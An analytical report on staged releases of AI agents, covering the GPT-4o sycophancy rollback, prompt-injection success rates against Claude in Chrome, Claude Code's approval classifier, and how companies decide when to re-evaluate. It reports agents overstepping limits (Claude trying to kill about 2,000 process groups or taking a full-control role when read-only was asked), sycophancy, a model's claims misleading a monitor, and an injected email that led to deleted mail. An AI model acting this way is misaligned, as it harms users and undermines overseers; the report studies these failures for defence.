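The experts were better placed to notice the problem, but OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. They were also judging several changes at once. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes involving feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused sycophancy together.

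The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday, so OpenAI's two days of close monitoring came after the full launch. By Sunday, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people only if OpenAI had been watching for this problem.

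OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and will block launches over behavioral problems even when user trials look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. Unlike ratings, these comments can describe problems the company had not thought to measure.

### What a rollback leaves behind

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not reverse actions the agent has taken outside that configuration. The agent may already have sent money or revealed a secret, whereas rolling back a search page repairs most of the damage because the next search works again. Google also says that its basic method for calculating the harm from a canary release covers lost service but not incidents such as a data leak.

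The size of a canary is therefore a poor measure of its risk. An agent that only reads invoices can do limited harm to 5% of suppliers, but one that can change bank details might lose a large sum in a single session. The wholesaler could hold each payment for a day before the bank sends it, so that a rollback could cancel any payments still waiting. The delay would not protect against harmful emails, so the agent's use of email needs more testing before the canary begins.

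Some harms also take longer to appear than the canary lasts. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work. That might be a second for a web request but a month for an agent that closes a company's monthly accounts. Even then, a supplier might not report a missing payment until the following month, after the canary had ended with no problem recorded.

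On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change to its coding agent that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the bug, and Anthropic at first found complaints about the agent hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It fixed the bug on April 10 and now plans to add waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. A canary release made up mostly of short, uninterrupted sessions would still have missed this bug.

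Users can also change how they use a feature after the canary ends. Google notes that the mix of requests during a launch can differ substantially from later use. Early users of the payment tool may try small invoices and move on to larger ones only months later, when they may have stopped checking its work. Fraudsters may ignore a tool that pays 1% of suppliers but study it once it pays everyone. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

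A company can look for these slower effects by keeping a small group on the old version for several months after launch. The comparison becomes harder to interpret over time because other parts of the product also change, which is why Hodgson advises against running experiments for more than a few weeks. For an agent that handles money, a less precise comparison after six months may still reveal losses that would not show up in a three-day canary.

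## How agent products are opened up in stages and what triggers a new evaluation

AI companies usually launch an agent to only some users and require it to ask them before doing anything risky. The companies relax both limits over time, and users often relax the second one themselves.

### Claude in Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a browser extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms for them. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users controlled which sites Claude could work on, and Claude had to ask before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services. It ran its safety tests in an experimental autonomous mode that users could turn on, so the results came from a riskier configuration than the default.

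In the main test, which covered 123 cases, prompt injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before Anthropic added the safeguards, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's emails. An 11.2% success rate would be alarming in a finished product, but this was a pilot, which Anthropic started because internal tests can't reproduce all the sites people visit and the requests they make. It asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

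Anthropic then widened access twice.

| Date | Who could use it | Attacks in the test | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 | Everyone on a paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3% with newer models |

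The falling rates each come from a different test, so they may not show steady progress. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the newer test, attacks against the same model succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest ones available in November 2025. The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks in the first test, but only about one in twenty in the newer one. The two tests may have differed in other ways too, but the 1.4% was clearly a poor guide to how the extension would cope with better attackers. The newest results, close to 0%, could also prove a poor guide as attackers improve.

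The 2026 release also lets the agent do more alone. By default, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) now checks each action, and users who want to approve actions themselves have to change a setting. Because Anthropic increased the number of users and the agent's autonomy at the same time, it will be harder to tell which change caused any new problem. The published rates also cover only attacks. They don't show how often Claude does something unwanted without an attacker, such as ordering the wrong item, which matters more when no person is approving each action.

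### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released its first browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025 to US subscribers on its most expensive plan. In July, it combined Operator with other tools in ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI opened the new agent to the Pro, Plus and Team plans and promised that it would ask permission "before taking actions of consequence". Business and education customers had to wait a few weeks, and the agent was not yet available in Europe or Switzerland, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*.

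OpenAI set controls on ChatGPT agent's actions according to their risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* describes confirmations before any high-impact action, a block on bank transfers, and a "Watch Mode" for critical tasks such as sending email, which pauses the agent if the user stops paying attention. OpenAI also limited Pro users to 400 messages a month and Plus and Team users to 40.

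Blocking transfers was a sensible way for OpenAI to launch the agent without first showing that it could handle money. But running the agent under the block gives no evidence about how it would handle transfers, however long it runs, so OpenAI would have to test them separately before lifting the block.

By September 2026, OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, relied less on constant supervision. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and write rules about what a dot may do, and that a separate check runs before the dot acts.

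### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and some turned off permission checks to avoid them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

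The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that they could not mislead the classifier, as Mythos 5's claims about a simulation had misled a monitor.

Anthropic first tested the classifier on its own employees' work. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting the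 project's history.

Auto mode began as an option. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers temporarily kept the old default so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Before changing the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research attack the classifier, then strengthened it, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study comparing the classifier with human reviewers. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

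That is a large gap, but the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic's evidence comes from real use, which avoids this problem. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their caution. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

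Whether auto mode makes a user safer depends on what that user did before. It adds a check for people who ran sessions with permission checks turned off, which is how 25% of interactive sessions began. For someone who carefully read every request, Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression". An evaluator comparing the old and new defaults therefore has to know how people used the old one as well as how Anthropic designed it.

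### Autonomy that grows without a launch

Claude Code's users had been giving it more freedom long before auto mode became the default. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The median stretch hardly changed, staying at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the study.

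The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have trusted Claude more or given it longer tasks. A company that retested only when it released a model would have missed the change between releases.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, while users with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. This doesn't prove that experience makes users more trusting, because those who were wary from the start may have quit before their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched for problems.

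Users' settings provide more direct evidence that agents can gain permissions without Anthropic launching anything. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking permission. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that lets Claude run any Python program lets it do almost anything Python can do. The share of users with such settings was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

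People can also grant autonomy by paying less attention. In the study with paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The permission settings were the same throughout. The two kinds of change combine:

share of bad actions a person stops = share the person sees × share of those the person rejects

Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler starts by reviewing every payment and catches 80% of the wrong ones, so 20% go through. Six months later, she lets the model make half of the payments without asking, and she catches only 40% of the wrong ones she reviews. She now stops 20% of all wrong payments, and 80% go through. That is four times as many as before, although the model, tool and error rate are the same.

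The wording and timing of a request may affect how often people reject it. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. Some of that difference is expected, since people may reject a plan because they dislike its design, and most single commands are harmless. Still, evaluators should be wary of counting an approval request as a safeguard without measuring how often people reject it.

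### Employees as the first users

AI companies usually let employees use a new model before customers can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while employees use them, and adds protections against customer misuse at release.

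Employees' use of a product gives evaluators records they can't get from mocks. All 52 of the real cases in Anthropic's first test of auto mode came from employees' sessions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring internal deployment and replaying past conversations among its methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring this traffic in layers, with probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews cases the probes leave unresolved, agents that investigate further, and people who respond.

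But staff use is already a risky deployment. Employees may give the newest and least familiar model access to source code, computing clusters and the systems that train later models. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the actions in both cases.

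Anthropic's own assessment supports the worry. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that employees were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a group of risks that includes models tampering with an organization's systems, and cited the cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

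In a staged release, risk can therefore be high even when there are few users, and adding users may not increase it. Moving from employees to the public adds users but may also remove access to the company's most sensitive systems. A review just before the public release comes too late for the risks of staff use. Anthropic now also conducts a review before internal deployment.

Companies can protect against some of these risks by monitoring employees' agents more closely than they could monitor customers'. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls matter because an employee in a hurry can create a new configuration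 without telling anyone responsible for testing it.

### What should count as a new deployment

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote that any decision to give an AI system more affordances "should be subject to auditing". They say a model can gain affordances through new tools, more users, connections to more systems, a changed scaffold or the removal of a guardrail. They want an audit before each stage of a rollout, and they think even a change to the system prompt could warrant repeating an audit.

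Under this rule, every expansion of Claude in Chrome and the switch to automatic approval would have needed an audit. The rule is less clear about a user who clicks "don't ask again", because the click gives the model more freedom without a developer proposing or deciding anything an auditor could examine.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more flexible. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and treats access to tools and the level of human oversight as sources of risk. Developers run light tests at trigger points they define themselves, based on factors such as time, user access or affordances. They have to update their assessment if they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained tools or companies are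 using it in very different products.

The code also calls for testing with tools and scaffolds like those the model will have in deployment, including in products the developer is only planning or considering. But the developer still decides which plans are firm enough to test and which changes are large enough to matter.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the code and California's law. According to BlockPort's summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses risk every six months and revises its assessment if further training or a new integration raises the risk.

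The older, April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its safeguard requirements on capabilities. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The framework also covers major new features on an existing model if they make earlier safety reports out of date and the model might plausibly reach a threshold that those reports don't address.

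In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI rates the model on what it could do with suitable tools, so a later product that supplies those tools shouldn't change the rating. In Apollo's terms, the threshold concerns absolute capabilities, which new affordances don't change.

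This is a good way to anticipate dangerous abilities, but it doesn't help much with propensities. A model's rating can stay the same while a new tool, a longer run or the loss of a human reviewer makes it behave worse. Anthropic does try to assess misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It considers the expected harm from undiscovered severe forms low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

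Companies also keep changing their rules. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI in August 2026 described its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that safety documentation should be "required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", which would move one trigger well ahead of any product launch. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8. A statement that a product met a company's policy is therefore of little use unless it names the version.

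These rules are mostly about catastrophic or large-scale harm. None of them would require the wholesaler to retest its model before letting it pay bills of up to €500. A model's developer also may not know that a customer has connected a payment tool, so the company building the product has to set its own triggers for most ordinary failures.

### Retesting everything or waiting for a trigger

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that they put assurance ahead of cost. Their approach requires a lot of testing, because companies often change an agent's prompts, tools and permissions many times between model releases. If a full evaluation takes a week and a team makes 20 changes a month, the team has to keep about five evaluations running at all times or make changes more slowly.

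Reviewing everything can also make the reviews worse. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before using it in training again. The freeze was worthwhile because Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Evaluators who have to approve a constant stream of small changes could start approving almost everything, like the Claude Code users who approve 97% of requests.

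Fixed triggers cost less but let small changes build up. Suppose the wholesaler's model makes an error in 1% of runs, and each change to its instructions or tools multiplies the error rate by 1.05. If the wholesaler compares each version only with the one before, a rule that requires a full evaluation after a 25% increase will never apply. Yet after 20 changes, the error rate is about 2.7 times as high (1.05²⁰).

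The wholesaler can catch the buildup by comparing the current configuration with the last one it fully evaluated, rather than with last week's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the combined rise from 1% to 2.65%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would need only about 800 runs of each version. Detecting a single rise from 1% to 1.05% with the same reliability would take about 500,000 runs of each, so testing every change that thoroughly is impractical.

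This comparison requires the wholesaler to keep the old configuration working, which may be impossible if the model's developer has withdrawn the old model. If the test finds a problem, someone still has to work out which of the 20 changes caused it. Small changes can also interact, as Claude Code's prompt changes did in April 2026.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used time-based triggers to deal with gradual change. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for one after every three months of such progress. A time-based trigger is crude, but nobody can avoid it by splitting a large change into small ones. It can also be slow. At five percentage points every five weeks, the share of Claude Code users with allow-rules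 would rise by about 26 points before a six-month trigger took effect.

Some changes are serious enough to test immediately. For the wholesaler, these would include a new way to move money or contact outsiders, and any change that removes the need for a person's approval. It could run a short automatic test after smaller changes, and each month it could compare the current configuration with the last fully evaluated one. An unchanged product also needs retesting if attackers find better methods, as the results for Opus 4.5 show.

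The wholesaler can use changes in its clerks' habits to trigger a new evaluation in the same way. Its payment system already records who approved each transfer, so the company could run one whenever the share of payments that nobody reviewed rises by ten percentage points. To catch clerks who still approve payments but no longer read them, it could occasionally show them fake payments that contain errors and move no money, and count how many they reject.
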